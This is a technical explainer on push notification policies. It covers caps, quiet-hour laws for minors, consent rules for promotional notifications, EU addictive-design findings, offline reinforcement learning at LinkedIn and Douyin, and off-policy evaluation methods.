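The right number of messages varies by person and by day. O'Brien and colleagues use the example of a person following a breaking story. A fixed limit would stop the updates when they were most useful to that person. The best limit may also change with the policy, since a policy that chooses messages well can send more useful ones.

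Personal caps address part of this objection. LinkedIn once had the same hard daily cap for all its members. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) describes how the company learned a cap for each member instead. In live tests, the personal caps improved several engagement measures over both a single cap and caps set for groups. Twitter made a similar change, and for some groups set the minimum gap between notifications to 24 hours divided by the cap, according to Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume*.

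But a model sets the personal cap, and the model can be wrong. The main argument for a fixed cap is that it limits the damage when that happens. Suppose a fault gives every candidate message a high score for one day, in an app with 10 million users and 200 candidates per user. If each message sent carries a 0.01% risk that the user disables notifications, about 198,000 people would disable them without a cap, compared with about 5,000 under a cap of five. The real difference would probably be larger, because the two-hundredth message of the day is likely to be more annoying than the first.

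A cap limits how many messages the system sends, no matter how wrong the model is. The messages it allows can still do harm, and a cap so high that the policy rarely reaches it prevents only extreme over-sending.

An app can keep that protection and still serve the person following the news. A weekly limit of 14 notifications with a daily maximum of eight allows a busy day without raising the weekly total. Better still, the app can offer a button to follow a particular story and apply a separate, higher cap to its updates, because the person has then asked for the extra notifications and the app doesn't have to predict whether they want them.

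### Consent to advertising

Guideline 4.5.4 of Apple's App Store Review Guidelines allows developers to use push notifications for promotions or direct marketing only if customers have explicitly opted in through wording shown in the app itself. The app must also give them a way to opt out. The iPhone's standard notification permission prompt is therefore not enough. For example, a customer who accepts it to track a food delivery has not agreed to receive discount offers. Under the same guideline, developers can't require customers to accept push notifications in order to use the app, and Apple can withdraw a developer's access to the service for abuse.

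Android's rules are mostly technical. Android 13 introduced a permission that covers all of an app's ordinary notifications, advertising or not. Since Android 8, developers have had to assign each notification to a channel, a category that the user can turn off separately. Users can turn off promotions alone only if the developer puts them in a separate channel.

Google drew complaints in September 2026 over promotional notifications on its Pixel phones. Apple's guideline doesn't cover these, because it applies to developers who distribute apps through Apple's store. Phone makers have an unusual advantage as advertisers, because owners have good reasons to keep receiving their messages about updates, security or faults. Advertising in a channel for service messages relies on permission that people gave for something else. If people can refuse the ads only by turning off the channel, they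 lose the service messages too.

Sending promotions through a channel people need also distorts the measurement of harm. Few people will turn off such a channel, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that they accept the promotions. A company could learn more by moving the promotions to a separate channel and counting how many people leave it on.

### Notifications to minors at night

Two American states have written quiet hours into law. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars services with "addictive feeds" (the law's term) from sending notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. in the user's local time without verifiable parental consent. From September to May, the ban also covers 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. That leaves 11 hours on a school day, from 6 to 8 a.m. and from 3 p.m. to midnight. An app that waits at least four hours between notifications could send at most four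 in that time, even if its daily cap were higher.

Until the end of 2026, the statute's ban applies only to users the company actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027 it extends to everyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult. On 31 December 2024, a federal district judge blocked the state from enforcing the notification hours against members of NetChoice, an internet trade group that had sued. In September 2025 an appeals court let most of the law's provisions on feeds stand. A company has to check both the statute and the latest court order before deciding whether the hours are binding.

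New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, bans sending minors notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and the attorney general published draft rules in September 2025. The act sets its hours in Eastern time, whereas California uses the user's local time. For a New York teenager on holiday in Los Angeles, the New York hours would run from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., so a single night-time setting might not satisfy both laws.

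### Addictive design in Europe

The European Union has no comparable list of hours, but its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission has begun to apply that duty to features meant to keep people using an app. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names push notifications among the addictive features, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender system.

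The Commission suggested changes such as disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system, but it listed none for notifications. The finding still bears on how companies train notification policies. In it, the Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. A policy rewarded for visits is trained to make users open the app more often.

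The case against Meta is similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) lists push notifications among the features under investigation. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn infinite scroll and autoplay off by default, add genuine screen breaks, and have the recommender give less weight to engagement. Again, none of these changes is specific to notifications.

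Another finding against TikTok, in November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing people similar and possibly harmful videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* doesn't mention notifications. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they prefer. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

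All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before any final decision. Press reports of a fine in the November case describe a possible fine of up to 6% of annual turnover, not one the Commission has already imposed. Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) says the fine could come next year unless the company resolves the issue.

### What code can check

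Engineers can test some of these limits before release by replaying past candidate messages through the new system and looking for violations. The test has to cover every team that sends messages, as well as simultaneous requests. If two teams each see that a person has had four of five allowed messages, and both then send one, the person gets six. The system can prevent this by reserving a place under the cap before it sends each message.

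| Limit | What a test can check | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cap and minimum gap | Nobody exceeds the cap or gets two messages too close together | How strict to be, and which messages to exempt |
| Quiet hours | No delivery during those hours in the recipient's time zone, including when clocks change | Which messages are too urgent to wait |
| Consent to advertising | Messages labelled as promotions go only to people who opted in | Which messages are promotions |
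| Night-time rules for minors | No barred message goes to an account marked as a minor's without recorded parental consent | How to establish age, and whether the law covers the service |
| European duty to reduce risk | The company tracks measures such as night-time use | Whether the assessment and the remedies are adequate |

Even tests that look mechanical depend on how messages are labeled. For example, "Your trial ends tomorrow. Renew now and save 20%" both reminds the user of a deadline and advertises a discount. Code can block it for people who refused promotions only if someone has already labeled it a promotion.

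## Learning when to send from past data

Caps and quiet hours limit how often a policy can send, but it still has to learn which moments within those limits are worth using. Game-playing programs can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone, but a policy that learned this way on live users would have to begin by guessing when to send. If it checked every four hours and sent at random half the time, people would get three messages a day on average, some at night and some just after leaving the app. The policy could no longer reach people who disabled notifications in the first week of training, even after it improved.

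Companies train mainly on logs of past decisions, with a little random exploration. Suppose LinkedIn's system chooses at random between sending and not sending in 10% of its decisions. Half of those choices match what the old policy would have done, so the log departs from the old policy 5% of the time. A large log contains many single departures, but three in a row occur in only one of every 8,000 sequences of three decisions. Companies can therefore learn from the log what one additional message does, but very little about what happens when people get far more or far fewer messages all week.

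A policy's estimates for choices that are rare in the log can be badly wrong, a problem known as extrapolation error. At Facebook, Gauci and colleagues trained a push notification policy on logs from the system it was to replace. In its live test, the policy at first did no better than that system, possibly because of extrapolation error. It began to do better as the engineers retrained it each day on logs of its own decisions. They also used an automatic controller to keep the share of messages it sent close to the old system's, so the learned policy mostly changed which messages went out rather than how many.

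### The threshold rule

LinkedIn's best earlier system sent the top-ranked notification when the relative uplift passed a threshold τ:

$$\frac{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{send}) - P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})}{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})} > \tau$$

Both probabilities cover the same short period, which was four hours in the version described in Yuan and colleagues' survival-analysis paper. In their model, the longer someone has gone without a visit or a message, the less likely they are to visit in the next four hours. A new message resets that time to zero. The table gives invented values for a user who has a 10.4% chance of visiting within four hours of a message.

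| Hours since last visit or message | Chance of a visit if the system waits | Uplift from sending | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.4 points | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 7.3 points | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2.6% | 7.8 points | 2.9 |
| 24 | 1.9% | 8.5 points | 4.4 |

The threshold τ effectively sets the time between messages. If the user doesn't visit, a τ of 2 allows a message every eight hours, and a τ of 4 allows one a day. With τ at zero, the system sends at every check, which Yuan and colleagues say would almost surely annoy people. Engineers tuned τ on live users.

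Most of the uplift in this example comes from restarting the clock. If a message had no other effect, the user's modelled chance of visiting in the next four hours would still rise to 9.5%. After eight hours' silence, that rise would account for 6.4 of the 7.3 points. The rule therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which LinkedIn fitted to ordinary logs in which the timing of messages wasn't random.

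Even so, in a week-long test, the uplift rule raised sessions by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.51% compared with sending each notification as soon as it was available. A session is a run of page views on one device without a long break. The uplift rule also produced 0.67% more sessions than a simpler rule LinkedIn tried, which sent only to people with no more than one unseen notification on the badge.

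### Double Q-learning

LinkedIn's 2022 policy compares two learned values, Q(s, send) and Q(s, wait), and takes the action with the higher one, without using τ. Each value estimates the discounted number of visits if the system takes that action now and the best available action at every later check. Waiting can have the higher value because the notification stays in the queue and may increase visits more if sent later, when the user has been away for longer or has fewer unseen notifications. The policy can therefore hold back a notification even though its reward counts only visits and has no penalty for sending.

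To learn these values, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target for each decision in the log:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\; \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta);\; \theta^{-}\big)$$

Here r is the visit reward before the next check, and s′ is the state at that check. The current network, θ, picks the next action, and the older copy, θ⁻, estimates that action's value.

The older copy is meant to reduce the overestimates described earlier. Suppose sending and waiting at the next check are both actually worth 3 visits, but the current network estimates 3.3 for sending and 2.9 for waiting. Ordinary Q-learning uses the higher estimate, 3.3. Double Q-learning also picks sending, because the current network rates it higher, but uses the older copy's estimate of its value. If that estimate is 2.9, the overestimate is avoided.

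The errors add up from step to step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) cites a formula for random errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With two possible actions, a single target can be too high by γε/3 on average, which is only 0.09 visits if ε is 0.3 visits and γ is 0.9. But each estimate feeds into the one for the step before, and if every step adds the same overestimate, the total reaches γε/(3(1 − γ)), or 0.9 visits.

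Overestimates can change a decision only if they are larger for one action than the other. This is likely in notification logs because the old policy usually took one action far more often. In tests on Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an ordinary Q-network's scores dropped when it began to overestimate, and that the two-network version learned more steadily. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the two-network version only partly fixes the problem. The older copy is an earlier state of the same network, so the two share many of their errors. Neither network has training data on choices missing from the log, a problem LinkedIn later tackled with conservative Q-learning.

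LinkedIn tested the new policy against the threshold rule for a week.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions | +0.30% |
| Notifications | −3.49% |
| Click rate | +4.53% |
| Unfollows | −4.37% |

All four changes were statistically significant. Sending fewer messages would normally reduce visits, so the rise in sessions suggests that the policy chose better moments to send them. The evidence on harm is weaker, since most of the fall in unfollows came from sending fewer messages. Sessions are also an imperfect measure of benefit. LinkedIn starts a new session after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who glances at the app once an hour generates more sessions than someone who reads it for an hour.

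### Decision Transformers

Q-learning is hard to train partly because its targets depend on the network's own estimates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed a method that avoids this. They train a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on logged sequences of the form

$$R_1, s_1, a_1,\; R_2, s_2, a_2,\; \dots$$

where R is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end of the record. The record is already complete, so anyone can work out each R by adding up the rewards that came afterwards. The network learns to predict the action from the return-to-go, the state and the recent history. At run time the engineers enter a high return, and the network outputs the action that tended to precede such returns in the log. After each step they subtract the reward just received from the target. Chen and colleagues illustrate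 the idea with a model that learns from random walks through a network of points. When they request the highest possible return, it finds the shortest route.

A Decision Transformer imitates the old policy, selectively. By Bayes' rule, the probability it learns is

$$P(\text{send} \mid s, R) = \frac{P(R \mid s, \text{send})\, P(\text{send} \mid s)}{\sum_a P(R \mid s, a)\, P(a \mid s)}$$

where P(a | s) is how often the old policy took each action in that state. Suppose the old policy sent 80% of the time. A high return came after 20% of the sends and 30% of the waits, so waiting was better. But among the histories with high returns, the share that began with a send is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.06), or 73%. A model that takes the likelier action will send. For it to wait, high returns would have to be more than four times as common after waiting. A Decision Transformer can therefore inherit over-sending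 from the policy that produced its data.

It can also learn to repeat actions that succeeded only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling problem with three actions, which the logging policy took equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the records that ended with a reward of 1, a third used the gamble. A model trained to match that reward will therefore gamble a third of the time and average −0.17 instead of the 1 it could always get, however much data it has.

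Disabled notifications are bad luck of this kind. In the earlier break-even example, a message with a 2% chance of an open carried a 0.1% risk of losing 100 future opens, so the app should have waited. In the log, 999 out of 1,000 people who got that message kept notifications on. Requesting a high return excludes the one who didn't, so sending looks only 0.1% less successful. That figure would be the same if the loss were 1,000 opens, because the method accounts for how often the loss happens but hardly for its size.

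Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, point to another weakness. Suppose one user got well-timed messages in the morning and a burst in the evening, while a similar user had a bad morning and a good evening. Neither day earned a high return, so a Decision Transformer has no good example to copy. Q-learning values each step separately and can combine the good morning with the good evening. Their remedy is to work backwards through each record and replace a disappointing outcome with a learned estimate V of what the user's state was worth:

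$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\; V(s_t)\big)$$

In a small grid world whose data contained no near-optimal routes, a plain Decision Transformer scored 15.9, conservative Q-learning 40.0 and the combined method 42.2.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle which approach is better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learning from returns is certain to find the best policy only under strict conditions, including nearly predictable outcomes and data that cover expert behaviour. People's responses to notifications are far from predictable. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) compares the methods in a simulated phone network and recommends conservative Q-learning as the default when outcomes are noisy. In the test where phone users moved about most, conservative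 Q-learning scored 84.8 and the Decision Transformer 81.5, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. But the standard error over the 30 test runs was about nine points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compares methods on simulated walking tasks where the reward came only at the end. The Decision Transformer did much better than conservative Q-learning, averaging 75.4 against 40.8. A simpler method, training a small network to imitate only the best tenth of the records, averaged 78.2 and took about a third of the training time.

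### Return targets at LinkedIn

LinkedIn moved to a Decision Transformer because it trained more reliably than conservative Q-learning. Ocejo and colleagues report that conservative Q-learning often became unstable when they gave it more information about users, and that training it repeatedly on the same data could produce policies that behaved very differently. The Decision Transformer stayed stable with more than ten times as many features, and its results were consistent enough for the engineers to train less than a third as many candidate policies. They accept that the method may not find the best policy, because a recommender needs steady improvement more than a perfect solution.

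The original way of setting the target didn't suit notifications. It subtracts each reward from the target as the reward arrives, but a click may come hours later, after the system has made its next decision. There is also no obvious return to request, because twelve visits a week may be ordinary for one person and impossible for another. Requesting an impossible return can produce erratic decisions.

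LinkedIn's model therefore learns the range of returns that is realistic for each user at each moment. It does this by quantile regression, which penalises a guess R̂ of the return R by

$$\rho_\alpha = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(R - \hat{R}) & \text{if } R \ge \hat{R} \\ (1-\alpha)\,(\hat{R} - R) & \text{if } R < \hat{R} \end{cases}$$

With α = 0.7, the loss is 0.7 for guessing one visit too few and 0.3 for guessing one too many. The 70th percentile, the level that 70% of returns fall below, gives the lowest average loss. LinkedIn's targets centre on this percentile, so the system aims for a result that is good for that user, but not necessarily their highest. The model interpolates percentiles it hasn't learned. If the 50th percentile is two visits and the 75th is three, the target for the 70th is 2.8.

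The model does this separately for several rewards: predicted clicks, the number of actual visits, and volume penalties. A penalty is a negative reward, so a high percentile means a small penalty. A target at the 70th percentile therefore corresponds to sending less than in most similar histories. Ocejo and colleagues call these penalties adaptive but don't publish a formula.

Separate targets can be hard to meet together. By definition, about 30% of histories pass the 70th percentile on any one reward, but if the three rewards varied independently, only 2.7% would pass it on all three. If people visit more in weeks when they get more messages, histories with many visits and few messages will be even rarer, and the model will have few examples to imitate. LinkedIn deals with this by trying different combinations of targets in live tests.

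LinkedIn collected the logs over one week by running its Q-learning policy, with some random decisions, on 2% of users, so the new model had a fairly careful policy to imitate. LinkedIn ran one-week tests, each on 2% of users, to measure what each part of the design added.

| Change | Sessions | Notifications | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Decision Transformer | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
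| Learned return targets | Not significant | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | Not significant |
| Complete system | +0.72% | −1.68% | Not significant |

The learned targets account for most of the fall in volume and didn't significantly change sessions. The basic version, which used one fixed target for each group of users, accounts for most of the gain in sessions. But this version also had more information about users than the Q-learning policy, so the 0.51% doesn't measure the effect of the algorithm alone. LinkedIn tried giving the same information to a larger Q-learning network and couldn't train it reliably.

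LinkedIn uses four past decisions because using eight added much more to the serving cost with almost no further gain in accuracy. Compared with using one, four raised the accuracy of predicting logged actions by 0.19% and the serving cost by 25%, while eight raised accuracy by 0.20% and cost by 60%. The best model predicted 96.7% of the logged actions correctly, which measures how well it reproduces the old policy's decisions, not whether those decisions were right.

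### A system that sets its own schedule

LinkedIn checks every user on a fixed timetable. Douyin's previous system planned each person's pushes before the day began, under a fixed overall budget, and couldn't react to what the person did later. Zhang and colleagues describe a replacement with three parts, which they call agents, for planning, execution and filtering.

The *planning agent* is a Decision Transformer whose output is the time until the system next considers that user. Predicting an exact time is difficult because most gaps are short and a few are very long, and because an error of half an hour matters more in a ten-minute gap than in a ten-hour one. The agent instead estimates the probability that the gap should exceed each of 100 boundaries τ, and combines them:

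$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{100} (\tau_k - \tau_{k-1})\, P(\text{gap} > \tau_k)$$

With only four boundaries, at 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 3 hours. Some events, such as a livestream by a creator the user follows, also wake the system early.

The *filtering agent* is a small network that predicts, from information about the user and the time of day, whether the full system would send anything. It rejects unpromising requests before the app spends computing power on ranking videos, and accounts for most of the 79.42% reduction in computing. It also enforces fixed pauses, lasting minutes rather than hours, after a push and after a visit. When Douyin's engineers tried stricter filtering, the number of active days fell only slightly when the average gap between checks grew by up to 20 minutes, but fell sharply when it grew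 by 60. They chose the strictness to balance activity against computing use, so the setting isn't evidence of how much rest users want.

The *execution agent* ranks the available content and decides whether to send. It learns by imitation too, but corrects the old policy's mistakes using a weight:

$$w = \text{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,[\,Q(s, a_{\text{log}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{other}})\,]\big)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the old policy sent a notification, but the estimated value of waiting is enough higher than that of sending that w = 0.2. The training target is then 20% send and 80% wait. A plain Decision Transformer does not make this correction.

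The correction depends on how accurate the learned values are. In the comparison described earlier, values learned directly from logged returns produced an early gain in activity that faded, while values learned with the Bellman equation produced a lasting gain. The likely reason, for which Zhang and colleagues cite Yamagata and colleagues, is that returns earned under a poor policy understate what a good one could achieve.

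They left learned values out of the planning agent. A planned time affects users only indirectly, because the filter or the execution agent may still block the push, so the link between a plan and its reward is very noisy. In their experience, adding a value estimate there can improve results, but it makes the planner harder to tune and can easily lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward or its estimate. For instance, a few lucky successes after very short gaps could raise the estimated value of short gaps, and the planner would then choose them everywhere. But without the estimate, the planner has the usual weaknesses of a Decision Transformer, including poor handling of rare, large losses.

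The positive reward is 1 when someone becomes active that day and 0 afterwards, so the agent gains little by messaging people who have already visited, but it can gain by reaching regular users before the day ends. In the evening it became more likely to message habitual users who hadn't yet opened the app, and less likely to message people who rarely open it. A reward that resets daily can therefore favour late messages, whether or not the evening is a good time for the user.

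Douyin ran its live test for 14 days and reported what each agent contributed.

| Part | Days of user activity | People revoking permission |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +0.1808% | −0.9781% |
| Execution | +0.1035% | −0.6843% |
| Filtering | No figure given | −0.2465% |
| Complete system | +0.2843% | −1.9089% |

Planning had the largest effect on both measures. The engineers attribute the gain in activity mainly to better-chosen times, when more requests passed the filter and the execution agent. They credit wider spacing with reducing fatigue and revocations. The share of pushes that came within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 35.93%, and the median gap between pushes rose by 25.6%.

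The share of users who got 1 to 20 pushes a day rose by 20.31%, while the share who got 21 to 30 fell by 6.87%. As already mentioned, the share who got more than 30 fell by 9.30% and the share who got none fell by 4.06%. If these are shares of one fixed group of users, the changes must cancel out, which is possible only if between about 17% and 31% of users were getting 1 to 20 pushes to begin with. The rest were getting either none or more than 20, but the published figures don't show how many people were in each of those groups.

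Zhang and colleagues don't report the total number of pushes, which could have risen or fallen. A person who moves from none to ten a day adds ten, while one who moves from 35 to 20 removes 15. The new system also dropped the old one's fixed budget, so nothing in its design limits the total.

### What each system counts as harm

The companies trained their policies to avoid different things, and they also chose which signs of harm to publish.

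| System | Harm in the training reward | Sign of harm in the live test | Compared with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2022 | None | Unfollows: −4.37% | Threshold rule | 1 week |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Volume penalties | Click rate: no significant change | Conservative Q-learning | 1 week |
| Douyin, 2026 | A negative reward, with disablement as the example | People revoking permission: −1.9089% | Schedule planned in advance | 14 days |

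Douyin's measure is the most direct, since an unfollow rejects only one type of notification. LinkedIn's 2025 test used click rate as its guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse, and LinkedIn reported no figures for unfollows or disablements. A steady click rate offers little reassurance, since people can keep clicking the messages they like while growing tired of the rest. In 2022, Yuan and colleagues mentioned disablement as a possible negative reward but based their reward only on visits.

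Each company measured its gains against its own system, so we can't use the percentages to rank the methods. A 0.72% rise in sessions over a tuned Q-learning policy may be harder or easier to achieve than a 0.28% rise in active days over a rigid daily plan. Douyin tested LinkedIn's 2025 method on its own users, adjusting how often the method checked them so that it used about as much computing as the old system. Active days fell by 0.0670% and the number of people revoking permission rose by 0.0205%. Both changes are tiny, and the engineers who tuned the method were building a competing one. The limit on computing also put LinkedIn's method at a disadvantage, because it has to check every user on a schedule. LinkedIn can do that for millions of users every few hours, but Douyin has more than a billion users and ranks new videos at every full check.

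## Testing a policy on logs and in simulation

Most of the policies that training produces can be worse than the one they are meant to replace. Yuan and colleagues showed this in a simulator they built to resemble LinkedIn's notification queue. They trained 128 double Q-learning policies on the same simulated data, varying settings such as the learning rate and the size of the network, and ran each one in the simulator. Only 38 of them (30%) brought in more visits than the policy that had produced the data.

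Running a policy in simulation can't annoy real people, so the engineers could try every policy and count the visits. Before trying policies on real users, they have to identify the good ones by off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how a new one would perform. This works only if they planned for it when they set up the log.

### What the log has to contain

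The logging policy has to make some decisions at random. If it always sends in a certain situation, the logs will contain no examples of what happens when it waits, no matter how many records there are. With 10% exploration, as LinkedIn used, the system takes its usual action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. At six checks a day, that changes about two decisions per person per week.

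The log also has to record the probability of each action when the decision is made. Engineers who calculate it later may use a newer model or different information about the user. If an action had a probability of 2.5% but was recorded as 5%, it will count for half as much as it should. Daily caps can cause the same kind of error, because once a person has reached the limit, the probability of sending is zero, whatever the policy prefers.

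Finally, the log has to include the messages the system held back. Twitter's logs contained neither held-back messages nor random decisions, and O'Brien and colleagues planned to add both.

Exploration need not be equally likely everywhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Facebook's push policy as sending with probability

$$\pi(\text{send} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,\,\text{send}) - Q(s,\,\text{drop}))}}$$

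If the two values are equal, the probability of sending is 50%. If sending is ahead by 3, it is 95%. Most of the random choices therefore happen when the estimated values are close, so they lose little value. But if sending is ahead by 7, the system drops the message less than once in a thousand times, and the log contains almost no evidence on whether that gap is correct.

### Weighting the records

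Let π be the logging policy and π* the new one. In a given state s, the new policy's expected reward is the average reward r̄ of each action, weighted by how often the new policy would take it. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

$$\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\, \bar r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \bar r(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's actions, with each reward multiplied by a weight, π*/π, so engineers can calculate it from the log. This method, called importance weighting, requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

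Suppose the log contains 1,000 decisions in the same state, where the old policy usually sends a notification and the new one would always wait. With 10% exploration, the old policy waits 5% of the time, so about 50 of the decisions should be waits. By chance there are 56, and seven of them are followed by a visit. Each wait has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each send has a weight of zero, so the estimated chance of a visit under the new policy is 20 × 7/1,000 = 14%. With one more visit, the estimate would have been 16%.

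That estimate is a little high because the log happened to contain more waits than expected. Self-normalised weighting corrects for this by dividing by the total weight, 56 × 20 = 1,120, instead of by 1,000. This gives 140/1,120 = 12.5%, the visit rate among the people for whom the system waited.

For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. A visit after step t gets the weight

$$w_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

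The product stops at t because later decisions can't affect earlier visits. Suppose the new policy departs from the usual action at three steps. If the logging policy happened to make the same three departures in a history, they multiply that history's weight by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. In a week of 42 checks, the other 39 decisions each multiply it by 1/0.95, which brings the weight to about 59,000.

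If every user has three such steps, only about 17 people in a million will have a history that matches the new policy all week. Everyone else has a weight of zero, so the estimate depends only on those 17 people. If two of them are on holiday, the new policy looks bad. LinkedIn's first learned policy raised sessions by 0.30% in its live test, and no estimate based on 17 people could detect a difference that small.

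Engineers can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 17 if 17 weights are equal and the rest are zero. A log of a million users can therefore contain less usable evidence about a particular policy than a small survey.

### LinkedIn's three estimators

Yuan and colleagues compared this whole-history method with two alternatives that keep the weights smaller. The simplest, one-step weighting, uses only the ratio for the current decision:

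$$w_t = \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The weight never exceeds 20 in the example, however long the history. But the estimate assumes that, at each decision, users are in the condition the old policy left them in. Suppose the old policy sends two messages a day and the new one would send six. Suppose also that a message adds five visits per 100 people if they have already had two messages that day, but only one if they have had five. Nearly all the logged decisions concern people who have had two or fewer, so one-step weighting estimates about as many visits from the sixth message as from the third. It therefore tends to overrate policies that send too much.

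State-marginalised weighting also corrects for how often users would be in each state:

$$w_t = \frac{p^*_t(s_t)}{p_t(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here p is the share of users in that state at step t under the old policy, and p* is the estimated share under the new one. Suppose 20% of users have at least three unseen notifications at noon on Wednesday, and the new policy would raise that to 30%. If both policies favour the same action for a user in that state, the user gets a weight of 1.5/0.95, or about 1.6, no matter how many decisions came before.

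To estimate p*, engineers start at the first check, where both policies face the same users. They weight each record by the first decision, use those weights to count how many people reach each state at the second check, and repeat the process for later checks. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) introduced this method, which avoids multiplying weights across a user's whole history. According to Yuan and colleagues, the method's variance grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, while the variance of whole-history weighting grows exponentially.

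This method requires engineers to count the users in each state, and there may be too many states. Four features with ten levels each give 10,000 combinations, and eight give 100 million. Yuan and colleagues leave out features that notifications can't change, such as the user's language, and divide the rest into bins. More bins reduce the bias but increase the variance. The choice of bins matters particularly for over-sending, because if the top bin is "three or more messages today", the method treats someone who has had ten messages like someone who has had three.

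The engineers tested all three methods on the 128 simulated policies, where they knew the true answers.

| Estimator | What it corrects for | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole action history | Every decision up to the visit | Lowest | Highest |
| State-marginalised | The current decision and how often users reach each state | Middle | Middle |
| One-step | The current decision only | Highest | Lowest |

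LinkedIn used the state-marginalised method to choose the policy for its first live test. For its later system with several rewards, it used the one-step method because whole-history weights varied too much. The one-step estimates ranked six policies in much the same order as live tests did, but were consistently too high.

Choosing the best of many estimates creates a further error. Suppose all 128 policies were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 1%. The highest estimate would be about 2.6% above the truth, because it would be the one with the largest upward error. Engineers can correct for this by estimating the chosen policy's value again on data from users not included in training or selection.

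### Adding a prediction

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the outcome with a model and use the log to correct the model's mistakes. This is the doubly robust estimator. For a single decision, it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(s_i, \pi^*) + w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for an action and q̂(s, π*) is the prediction for what the new policy would do. In the example with 56 waits, suppose the model predicts that 10% of people will visit if the system waits. That implies 5.6 visits, but there were seven. The correction is 20 × 1.4/1,000 = 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 12.8%.

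The method is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. A good model also leaves smaller errors for the large weights to multiply. Neither helps much if the log has almost no examples of what the new policy would do, because the estimate then depends on the model's extrapolation.

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) recommend the doubly robust estimator for comparing policies that choose among versions of a push notification at the online marketplace Thumbtack. They warn against relying on a prediction model alone. On public data from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the true click rate of one policy was 0.420%, but a prediction model's 95% interval ran from 0.438% to 0.474%. The weighted and doubly robust intervals were about 20 times as wide and included the true rate. The model's interval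 was narrow because its error was nearly the same in every resample of the data.

An estimate can also be accurate for the wrong reward. Thumbtack's reward was a same-day response, but the company cared about conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days. People who responded on the day were more likely to convert later. Across the five versions of the message, however, the correlation between same-day responses and 30-day conversions was about −0.8, so the versions that did best on the day tended to do worst after a month. Both can be true because active people respond and convert more whichever version they get. A policy trained on the same-day reward would have favoured the worse versions, and even a perfect estimate of that reward would not have revealed the problem.

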